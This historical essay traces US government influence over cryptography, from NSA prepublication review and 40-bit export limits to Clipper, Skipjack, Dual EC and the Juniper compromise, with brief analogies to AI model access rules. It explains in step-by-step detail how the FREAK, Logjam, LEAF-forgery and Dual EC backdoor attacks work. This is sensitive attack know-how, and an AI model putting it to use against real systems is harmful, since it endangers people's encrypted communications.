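The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA asked the group to support a law that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptography papers without the agency's permission.

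The group refused, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, and in 1981 they proposed a trial of one.

The NSA would consult the technical societies and then decide which subjects it wanted to see papers on. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and according to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, it could also ask an author not to publish at all. It was to return manuscripts promptly and explain its requests "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could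 ignore the process, including the outcome of an appeal, without penalty.

Authors submitted papers to the NSA and the journal together, so the agency gained very little time. MIT was already sending the NSA its cryptography papers on the same day it sent them to outside colleagues for comment. The NSA feared that under this arrangement a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would circulate before anyone could react.

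Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step towards a compulsory one. He also thought the NSA had its priorities wrong. He believed the greater danger to the country was that spies could steal from poorly protected businesses, and that the NSA itself would remain effective only if the field kept advancing.

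### How many papers the NSA stopped

The record is thin, and almost all of it comes from the agency:

| Account | Papers submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Landau, on the position by 1982 | 35 | NSA requested changes or deletions in 2 |
| Wallerstein, 1982 | about 46 | NSA had concerns about 2, both settled |
| Landau, January 1988 | more than 500 | NSA requested changes in "a small number"; at least one author did not publish |
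| Markoff, August 1989 | no total given | NSA approved about 93% |

The last row comes from *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a New York Times report (Markoff, 1989). If the 93% applied to 500 papers, the NSA would have objected to about 35, a higher rate than two in 46. But the agency didn't explain what counted as approval, and by 1988 it had stopped giving exact figures. There is also no count of researchers who avoided a subject because they expected trouble, and Landau reports that some computer scientists found even voluntary submission chilling.

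Forty-six submissions to the scheme was a respectable start in 1982, when the field consisted of a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the total grew more than tenfold by 1988. Plenty of researchers evidently saw little burden in sending a copy to the NSA. This record doesn't fit well with Pierce's 1984 judgment that the scheme had failed because researchers were ignoring it.

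### The Army's order against Fiat and Shamir

In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of Israel's Weizmann Institute found a practical way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Typing a password reveals it to whoever is checking. The researchers' method was a kind of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker without revealing anything that would help them impersonate the other person.

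A simplified version with small numbers shows how it works. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 77, which is 7 times 11. Alice's secret is 10. She publishes its square, 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. To prove who she is, she picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36. The checker then asks for one of two things:

- Her random number. She sends 6, and the checker confirms that its square is 36.
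- Her random number times her secret. She sends 60. The checker squares it, multiplies 36 by 23, and confirms that both results leave a remainder of 58.

An impostor can prepare for either request but would need the secret to be ready for both. The impostor therefore has a 50% chance of being caught each round, and a less than one in a million chance of getting through 20 rounds. The checker sees either a random number or a random number multiplied by the secret, and neither reveals the secret on its own. In practice the two primes have about 75 digits each, and working out Alice's secret from its published square is as hard as factoring their product. The full method was about 100 times faster than identification based on RSA, which made it suitable for the chip on a smart card.

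The three applied for a US patent in July 1986. In January 1987, three days before the deadline, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. By then the inventors had lectured on the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. Shamir had to ask the organisers of an upcoming conference in New York what to do about the paper he had submitted, since the order required them to destroy their copies.

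American computer scientists and a New York Times reporter telephoned the NSA, and within two days officials rescinded the order. The official reason was that the inventors weren't US citizens. The NSA wouldn't comment, but Shamir later told the conference that the agency's staff had been "extremely helpful behind the scenes".

Landau plausibly suggests that the NSA helped because researchers were voluntarily sending it hundreds of papers, which made it much easier to follow the competition. The Army had no such relationship to lose. The episode is weak evidence of whether authors would defy the NSA, because the agency seems to have been on their side this time.

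### Merkle's paper

Ralph Merkle's paper was a harder test of voluntary review. Merkle, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had designed encryption for ordinary computers. DES was meant for special chips, which can look up values in eight small tables, called S-boxes, at once. An ordinary processor has to do the lookups one after another, and Merkle estimated that this made DES five to ten times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His cipher Khufu does one lookup per round, in a much larger table that the computer builds in advance from the user's key, which can be up to 512 bits long. Merkle also wanted designers to publish the rules they used to choose S-boxes, something IBM and the NSA had declined to do for DES.

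Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. Xerox executives told Markoff that the NSA had said it preferred them not to publish. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper.

John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had a copy and didn't feel bound by Xerox's decision. In July 1989 he posted the full text to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached more than 8,000 sites. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. He also offered printed copies for $10, reasoning that export rules exempted anything already on sale to the public. A Xerox vice president denied that NSA pressure had played any part. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, Xerox said it wouldn't sue, and Merkle told Usenet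 readers that he disagreed with the posting.

Gilmore's claim about the threat is second-hand, but even by Xerox's account, the company knew the NSA's wishes and held back a paper it could legally have published. The Study Group had designed its appeal for authors, but here the author's employer decided. A company that sells to the government is much easier to influence than a tenured professor, and the developers covered by the voluntary AI framework of 2026 are more like Xerox.

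### Why open research survived

The scheme did little lasting harm mainly because the NSA had no power to enforce its requests, and this was also largely why the scheme was gentle. The agency had asked for a compulsory system and failed to get one, and the Justice Department had already concluded that the export rules couldn't lawfully restrain private papers on cryptography.

Weak law is only part of the explanation, however. In August 1982 the Defense, State and Commerce departments threatened to enforce the same export rules, forcing more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego, according to Pierce. Officials could evidently suppress research on doubtful legal grounds when nobody challenged them. Cryptographers had the Justice Department's opinion and the attention of the press. The voluntary design also helped to some extent, because authors could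 stop sending papers whenever they liked and the NSA wanted to preserve the arrangement.

The small size of the field also mattered, because the NSA's own mathematicians could read every paper. They seldom found one that worried them. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other sciences, where officials would find it much harder to judge what a single paper meant for national security.

Inman later thought he had worried too much about the academics. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying he would instead have taken an interest in how soon their systems could be available. Availability depended partly on export policy, because the Justice Department's objection covered ideas but not equipment, and companies still needed a licence to sell encryption devices abroad. In 1989 Davida complained that the United States led the world in cryptographic research,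 "but we have no products".

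## Export limits on strong encryption and the damage found in 2015

In the early 1990s, American firms could sell encryption of any strength at home but needed permission to sell it abroad, because export law still treated most encryption products as munitions. In 1992, the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, to exempt mass-market programs from the munitions rules if they encrypted data with one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4, and a 40-bit key.

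The program could use public-key encryption to deliver the 40-bit key, but the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be longer to be equally secure, because factoring an RSA public key is much quicker than trying every possible value. Encryption weakened to fit such limits became known as export-grade.

The State Department described the conditions in a newsletter and could change them without public comment. For its 1996 study, the National Research Council looked for the analysis behind the 40-bit figure and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Banks could export encryption of any strength for money transactions, and US-controlled companies could usually get licences to use stronger products in their foreign offices.

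After talking to senior officials, the council concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government learn about new products early, since a firm had to explain its product in detail to get a licence.

### Weak encryption at home

Netscape made two versions of its web browser, Navigator. The boxed version sold in the United States and Canada supported 128-bit keys. The version on the internet was limited to 40 bits, because people abroad could download it. Downloading was so much more convenient that the weak version became the more common one in the United States too. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the council expected many wouldn't.

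US information technology firms could write a second version of a program fairly cheaply, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. These firms made about half their sales abroad. The council concluded that the controls pushed large firms towards a "lowest common denominator" product that would pass export review and still sell at home. The FBI told the council that the controls might well have slowed sales of encryption products in the United States.

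Firms also couldn't predict what officials would approve. The reasons for a refusal were sometimes classified, and no independent body heard appeals. One company's government contacts had called approval a rubber stamp, but after more than a year it was still waiting for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Another company removed all the cryptography from a product, including features for checking users' identities that the rules allowed it to export.

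The controls could also help foreign spies. Intruders at a multinational company's support office in China apparently copied computer files and paper documents. File encryption would have reduced the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the usual export exception for US-controlled firms didn't easily apply.

### The 40-bit breaks and the Lotus Notes deal

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt an order sent to Netscape's online shop under 40-bit encryption. The order contained a fictitious name and address. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to try keys one by one, and found the right one in eight days, after trying a little more than half of the possible keys. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with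 a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tried more than 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

By then customers were telling Lotus, an IBM company, that they no longer trusted 40-bit encryption. Lotus wanted to offer 64-bit keys abroad in Notes, its program for email and shared documents. The Wall Street Journal's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes the developer Ray Ozzie as saying the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution".

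Charlie Kaufman, who worked on Notes, posted the technical details to a mailing list (Kaufman, 1996, *Re: Lotus Notes*). Notes chose a random 64-bit key for each piece of data it encrypted. If the data involved the International Edition, the program also encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached the result to the data. The NSA could recover the 24 bits with its private key and search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, about 16.8 million times as many keys. At the MIT student's speed, a search that took the NSA 15 days would have taken another attacker about 700,000 years.

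A customer might have tried to strip out the attached bits, a problem similar to one with the government's Clipper chip for telephones. To prevent removal, the recipient's copy of Notes used the message key and the NSA's public key to recalculate what the attachment should be, and would not decrypt the data if the attachment was missing or wrong. Kaufman admitted that software couldn't prevent tampering entirely, but removing the attachment would require modifying the program at both ends.

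Foreign customers were much safer from criminals and business rivals under this arrangement than with 40-bit keys. But it created a single point of failure, because anyone who stole the NSA's private key could have reduced all of them to 40-bit protection at once. The arrangement also affected some Americans' data. Two users of the North American Edition had the full protection of a 64-bit key between themselves, but data they exchanged with an International Edition user carried the attachment.

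### What the delay achieved

The controls slowed the spread of encryption. Lotus strongly opposed them but conceded in a paper that they had succeeded by one important measure, since "no mass-deployed worldwide cryptography has emerged" and most communications were still unencrypted. The National Research Council also found that the controls had held back the use of cryptography abroad. US firms accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, and very few foreign firms offered encryption as part of ordinary office software.

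It is harder to say how much this helped intelligence collection. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where no limits applied, so lack of interest probably explains part of the delay. The major powers used their own ciphers, which were practically unbreakable, so the gains must have come mostly from targets that relied on commercial software, such as smaller governments, companies and criminals. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more messages in the long run.

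Outsiders can't check what the agencies learned from messages they could read only because of the export limits. The best available judgment is probably the National Research Council's, because most of its committee had seen classified material. The council concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, and that wider use was inevitable. It recommended relaxing the export limits gradually.

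### Foreign competitors and the relaxation of 2000

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States as of May 1999, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. Some foreign firms warned customers on their websites that American products might involve red tape and weak encryption.

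The count is weaker evidence than it looks. It doesn't show how many people used the products or how well they worked. The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals from an earlier round of the same survey and found serious flaws, including that a British product accepted single-character keys. The internet was also growing quickly, and Hoffman and colleagues left it to future research to separate the effect of that growth from the effect of US controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

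The German firm Brokat is better evidence. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a 1998 report by a federal advisory committee, which the survey quotes, Brokat had half of the European market within about four years. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped a rival enter a much larger business.

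Even good evidence that foreign firms sold comparable encryption had little legal force. In a 1996 executive order, President Clinton determined that exporting encryption products could harm national security even if comparable ones were available abroad. The order also said that officials couldn't disclose the facts about foreign products, or let a court review them, without revealing classified information. The Commerce Department, which took over encryption licensing that year, could consider foreign products but didn't have to.

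Officials nevertheless kept raising the limits, usually after members of the public had broken encryption at the existing ones:

| Export limit | Public break | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| 40-bit keys, from 1992 | 1995, in eight days | 56-bit keys allowed under the 1996 rules, for two years and with conditions |
| 56-bit keys | 1997, in five months; 1998, in under three days | International agreement in December 1998 to free most products up to 56 bits and mass-market ones up to 64 |
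| 512-bit public keys, from 1992 | 1999 | Limits on strength lifted for most private customers in January 2000 |

Besides the public breaks, the controls faced political and legal pressure. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1999 to loosen them, and opponents were challenging them in court on free-speech grounds (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*). In explaining why it loosened the controls, the government emphasised electronic commerce and keeping US firms competitive. It still maintained that export controls could be very effective, because a small group of industry leaders supplied much of the world's cryptography (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001).

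The January 2000 rule let firms sell encryption of any strength to private customers in any country not under sanctions or embargo. Firms first had to submit the product to the government for a technical review, and they could start exporting it 30 days later. Executive Order 14409 similarly provides for up to 30 days of government access to an AI model before American partners get it, whereas the encryption review delayed only exports.

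### FREAK

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS) to agree on an encryption method and a shared secret. The protocol's designers included export-grade methods to comply with US export law. Later versions of the standard dropped these methods and the main browsers stopped offering them, but many servers still accepted them, and the old code remained in the software libraries that browsers used.

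In 2015 researchers demonstrated an attack named FREAK, for "factoring RSA export keys". Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found the flaw while testing whether TLS software would accept messages in the wrong order. The attacker needs to control a point on the network between the user and the website, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption. The attacker intercepts the request and asks for export-grade RSA instead.
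2. The server sends its certificate, which contains its strong public key, followed by a temporary 512-bit key. It signs the weak key with its strong one, so the signature is genuine.
3. The attacker changes the label on the reply back to ordinary RSA and passes it to the browser.
4. Ordinary RSA doesn't involve a temporary key, so the browser should break off the connection. Because of a programming mistake, it accepts the weak key and uses it in place of the strong one.
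5. The browser encrypts the secret for the connection with the weak key. The attacker, who has factored the 512-bit number, decrypts the secret and can now read and change everything the user sends.

To catch such tampering, each side ends the TLS setup by sending a code calculated from all the messages it has seen. But the code also depends on the shared secret, so an attacker who has the secret can forge it.

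Generating a new key for every visitor takes a lot of computing, so many servers made one weak key and reused it until someone restarted them, typically days later. An attacker could therefore download the key, factor it in advance and attack visitors until the server changed it. In an early draft, Beurdouche and colleagues estimated that factoring would take weeks at most. When they tested keys from prominent websites on computers rented from Amazon, factoring took hours.

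Internet-wide scans suggested that more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted export-grade RSA. The mistake in step 4 affected most mobile browsers and most desktop ones, including versions of Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer.

### Logjam

Researchers found a second attack, Logjam, the same year. It exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a programming mistake in the browser. It targeted the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, in which each side raises a number to a secret power, divides the result by a large prime, and sends the other side the remainder. Export-grade versions limited the prime to 512 bits.

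The attacker again changes the browser's request, from ordinary to export-grade Diffie-Hellman. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and its remainder, and signs both. The signature doesn't cover the method's name, and the message has the same format for both methods, so the attacker can change the name back. The browser then sees a correctly signed reply with a rather short prime, which browsers at the time accepted. The attacker still has to work out the server's secret power from the remainder before the browser gives up.

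That would normally take far too long. However, most of the calculation depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse the results against every server with the same prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, did this for the two most common export-grade primes. Each took a week, with the first stages running in the idle time of 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores. After that, they could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. They could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it warning messages, which restarted its timer but were otherwise ignored.

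Their scans in March 2015 covered 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular web domains. About 45,100 of them, or 8.4%, accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and 92% of those used one of the two primes. One prime accounted for 82% because it was built into many versions of the widely used Apache web server. Two weeks of calculation therefore exposed more than 7% of the popular secure sites. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the time for each prime to about two days.

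### Why the weakness lasted

A user in Chicago visiting an American bank's website in 2015 could have been a victim of either attack, even though the export rules had never applied to connections inside the United States. The export-grade keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but after twenty years of progress in computing and mathematics, academic researchers could break them too. Servers still accepted the keys because removing an old method risked cutting off someone who depended on it, while keeping it seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested it.

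Programmers and protocol designers are partly to blame. The browser mistake in FREAK was avoidable, and Logjam would have failed if the server's signature had covered the name of the method. But neither error would have enabled these attacks without export-grade encryption to switch to. Adrian and colleagues similarly concluded that the complexity added by the export rules left software vulnerable for decades, even though the government eventually relaxed them. The two papers measure how many sites and browsers were open to attack, not how many people lost anything. Software makers fixed the exploitable flaws after the researchers reported them, and browsers began rejecting short primes.

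A permanent split between a full AI model for approved users and a weaker one for everyone else would be closer to the export rules than a month's delay would. If most customers could get only the weaker model, firms would have reason to build their security tools around it, much as software makers in the 1990s built products around 40-bit keys. A month's delay wouldn't leave anything comparable behind in other companies' software.

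The Logjam researchers also considered whether the NSA could eavesdrop without export-grade keys. In 2015 much of the internet relied on a few standard 1024-bit primes, which no export rule had weakened. The researchers estimated that special hardware costing roughly $13 million could do the advance calculation for one such prime in a year, though they warned that parts of the estimate were very rough. Breaking a single prime would have let an eavesdropper read traffic to about two-thirds of the virtual private network servers they sampled. Companies use these networks as encrypted links between offices and staff.

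Leaked NSA documents describe a system for decrypting this kind of traffic that collected the same inputs such an attack would need. The researchers thought this was consistent with a break of the 1024-bit prime but not proof of one, since the agency might have had another method. If the NSA had broken the prime, it had found a weakness that endangered American companies and had not warned them.

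## Secret designs and outside testers, from Clipper to Dual EC

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for DES that let the government decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the DES models, and the government promised to buy many of the new ones.

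The government announced the new chip, named Clipper, in April 1993. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key. Manufacturers would be able to export Clipper products freely, which they could not do with other strong encryption. But the NSA kept Skipjack's design secret, and every chip gave the government a way to recover the key to each conversation.

### The law-enforcement field

Each Clipper chip had its own secret unit key. The government planned to split a copy of that key into two shares and have a different agency hold each one, an arrangement known as key escrow. For every call, the two chips used a new session key, and the sender's chip transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, with three parts:

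- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other data (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted all three parts with a family key that was the same in every chip. Police tapping the line would record the LEAF along with the call, decrypt it with the family key and read the serial number. They would then get the two shares of the unit key from the agencies, combine them, and use the result to recover the session key.

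This worked only if people sent the LEAF, so a chip would not decrypt until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted session key was correct. It could verify only the checksum, and a 16-bit checksum has just 65,536 possible values.

### An invited panel approves Skipjack

When it announced Clipper, the government promised to let respected outsiders examine the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and report publicly. NIST invited 11 experts, who had to get security clearances and keep Skipjack's workings secret. Six declined, according to a news report archived on SecLists. The five who accepted included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's DES team, and David Maher of AT&T, who was then working on the Clipper phone.

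The panel met for three days in June 1993, when Skipjack's designer explained every feature, and for three more in July. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut, or by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for a search of Skipjack's keys to cost as little as a search of DES's keys did in 1993. The panel also concluded that Skipjack would be just as strong if its design became public. The secrecy had other purposes, including stopping people from building compatible devices that left out the LEAF.

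The members acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, and they had five weeks, so they mainly reviewed the NSA's own testing, in which dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. They also ran tests on an NSA supercomputer, with NSA staff helping to program them, and checked whether Skipjack was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. They left the LEAF and the escrow system for a later report because the government was still designing parts of the system.

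### Blaze's forged LEAFs

Blaze got access much less formally. When NSA staff came to Bell Laboratories to explain Clipper, he and a colleague asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary on Usenet. The visitors agreed enthusiastically. A week after the post appeared, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters, and he came home with samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer encryption card that used the same escrow scheme as Clipper. The agency asked him only to experiment with the cards and perhaps find interesting uses for them, and agreed that he could publish. He had no contract and received no money, according to an article archived by the EFF.

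Skipjack's design was still secret, so Blaze used the card to test how the chips forced people to send the LEAF. The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session, or a current one with a single bit changed. But it would check any random string he gave it, and on average one in 65,536 had a valid checksum. Each test took 38 milliseconds, and Blaze (1994) calculated in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that finding an acceptable fake would take about 42 minutes. The recipient's card would accept the fake and decrypt the message normally, but police would find only random bits where the serial number and session key should have been.

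With 60 cards working at once, the search would take less than 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to avoid wiretaps didn't need a search. The recipient's card could generate its own LEAF and feed it back to itself, so no LEAF crossed the line.

The attack didn't let anyone read other people's messages, and it was too slow for phone calls unless the caller had many cards. Blaze acknowledged both limits, and NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* emphasised them in June 1994. NIST added that government researchers had known and accepted that determined users could defeat the feature, but it cited no earlier document as evidence. Its better argument was that criminals could more easily use a different encryption device.

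A longer checksum would have prevented the forgery, but the 128-bit field was full, and enlarging it would have meant redesigning many components. Lotus Notes avoided the problem two years later, because the recipient's program could check the whole attachment.

Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with first suggesting, in a January 1994 Usenet post, that someone might forge the checksum by trial and error. Blaze used the card to prove that this worked and to measure how long it took.

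Clipper faded, and AT&T was the only company that built a full product around it. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better LEAF, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because a database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target. Police seem to have managed without it. Of the 3,194 wiretaps officially counted for 2010, police encountered encryption in six, and it didn't stop them from getting the evidence in any of those cases.

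### Skipjack after 1998

The NSA declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. According to *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), a group including Eli Biham and Adi Shamir wrote up their first observations the next day, after several hours of work. By July 2 they had an attack on a version that left out just three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations. A personal computer could carry it out in a few seconds.

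Biham, Biryukov and Shamir presented an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds in 1999 and described it in full in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). The attack uses a difference that can never appear between messages, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis relies on likely differences.

Skipjack divides each 64-bit block into four words. If two messages differ only in their second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words will be identical after round 16. But if they differ only in their first word after round 28, their fourth words must have been different after round 16. No key can therefore turn the first pattern into the second. An attacker can test a possible key by using it to work inwards from both ends of the cipher. If this produces the impossible combination, the key is wrong.

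The attack was impractical because it required at least 17 billion chosen messages, about 2.3 million terabytes of memory, and a quarter of the computation needed to try every key. Against all 32 rounds, the same method is slower than trying every key. The attack therefore didn't contradict the panel's judgment that the full cipher had no usable shortcut.

The outsiders did show that Skipjack had a thin safety margin, which matters to anyone planning to rely on a cipher for 30 years, because attacks tend to improve. The panel was unlikely to find this in five weeks, since nobody had published the technique in this form. The NSA's designers may have known something similar and chosen the number of rounds accordingly. DES also had one more round than Biham and Shamir's first attack could break.

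### The secret number in Dual EC

Clipper's designers said publicly that the government could decrypt communications that used the chip. Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST made a standard in 2006, offered similar but undisclosed access.

Encryption programs use a generator to stretch a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers. They send some of those numbers openly, for example to label a connection, and use others as secret keys. An eavesdropper who sees one number must therefore be unable to work out the next.

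Dual EC uses two fixed, public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. This is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding P to itself *s* times gives *s*P. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from P and *s*P to *s*. The generator starts with a secret number *s*, its state, and repeats two steps:

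1. It calculates *s*Q and outputs the horizontal coordinate of that point, leaving off the first 16 bits.
2. It calculates *s*P and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as its new state.

There is always some number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Someone who knows *d* can take an output, recover the point *s*Q and multiply it by *d*. Because *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q, the result is *s*P, which gives them the generator's new state. They can then run the generator themselves and predict all its later output. To recover the missing 16 bits, they only need to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next few bytes of output.

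The same trick works with small numbers if powers replace the points. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, with P = 10 and Q = 5. The secret number is 3, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, the value of P. If the state is 7, the generator outputs the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and its new state is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows the secret number can cube 17 to get 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14, the new state. They can then calculate the next output, 13, before the generator produces it.

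Whoever chooses the points can easily know *d* by picking one point and a secret number and calculating the other point from them. They could instead generate Q by a public procedure that leaves nobody knowing *d*. If they publish only the points, outsiders can't tell which method they used.

### Warnings about the standard

People drafting the standard noticed the problem early. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q had come from, according to emails reproduced in *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He wrote that it could have come from a safer procedure, "but NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

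Two people at the cryptography firm Certicom had worked out the back door by January 2005 but apparently didn't tell the standards committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the committee about it that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that letting others generate their own would be reasonable. NIST added instructions for doing so but recommended against it, and its testing programme would certify only products that used the official points. In spring 2006 academics pointed out a separate flaw: the output was measurably biased. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias.

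Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the back door public in a short talk at a conference in August 2007. They had replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret number, and in every trial 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they pointed out that nobody outside knew whether the designer had the secret number, but they expressly did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. That November, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier advised readers not to use Dual EC at all. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the number, and it kept the standard.

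Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and most cryptographers assumed nobody used it. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing leaked NSA documents, that the agency had engineered the weakness and pushed the standard internationally. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. Dozens of commercial encryption libraries turned out to offer Dual EC, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

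Richard George, the former NSA official who had defended the design of DES, said in May 2014 that exploiting the generator was much harder than people assumed and that nobody had managed it. But Bernstein and colleagues had posted results of successful attacks the month before. They and others had put their own points into four encryption libraries and attacked the connections those libraries made. With a 16-processor cluster, they broke a connection from one version of BSAFE in less than three seconds. Connections from the other version and from Microsoft's library took between one and about three hours. The attacks proved that whoever held the secret number could use it to exploit the generator, but not that the NSA had done so.

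RSA had accepted payment to change a setting, but the state had fuller control over some suppliers. *Special Request*, Heninger's slides on the history of cryptographic back doors, includes Crypto AG, which Boris Hagelin founded in Switzerland after the Second World War. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the firm in 1970, as The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. It sold machines with weakened encryption to governments around the world, which in effect paid the agencies to read their messages. Most of its staff didn't know, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months. The agencies gained decades of intelligence, while customers who had chosen a Swiss firm for its neutrality had no way to learn who owned it.

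### Juniper's changed constant

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which companies and the US government used for virtual private networks. In October 2008, Juniper added Dual EC to their operating system, ScreenOS, with its own Q instead of the NSA's. CyberScoop reported that Juniper told congressional investigators it had done so "at the request of a customer", which it refused to name. In a 2021 Bloomberg article, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, former employees said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC.

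After the 2013 leaks, Juniper said its devices should be safe because they used its own Q and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the second generator never ran. The code that called Dual EC left a shared counter at 32, and the loop containing the second generator ran only while that counter was 31 or less, so the devices used raw Dual EC output. The 2008 update had also lengthened the random labels that the devices sent openly from 20 bytes to 32, long enough to reveal the generator's state.

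From 2008 on, anyone with the secret number for Juniper's Q could have decrypted much of the traffic just by listening to it. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q, and outsiders don't know whether anyone had the number.

In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. They also had to change the value the software used to check that Dual EC was working, but little else. The intruder presumably knew the secret number for the new point and so gained access, while anyone who held the old number lost it. The output still looked random, so customers couldn't have detected the change by testing their devices. Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years.

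Juniper discovered the change in an internal code review and announced it on December 17, 2015. Its first repair only restored the old Q. Researchers around the world immediately began reverse-engineering the software. Checkoway's team bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q of their own, and decrypted connections using only the recorded traffic. After the press reported these findings, Juniper promised to remove Dual EC.

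In 2020 Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism the NSA created, according to Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). Bloomberg identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two anonymous people involved in the investigation. NSA officials told Senate staff in 2018 that the agency had a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but the agency later said it couldn't find the report.

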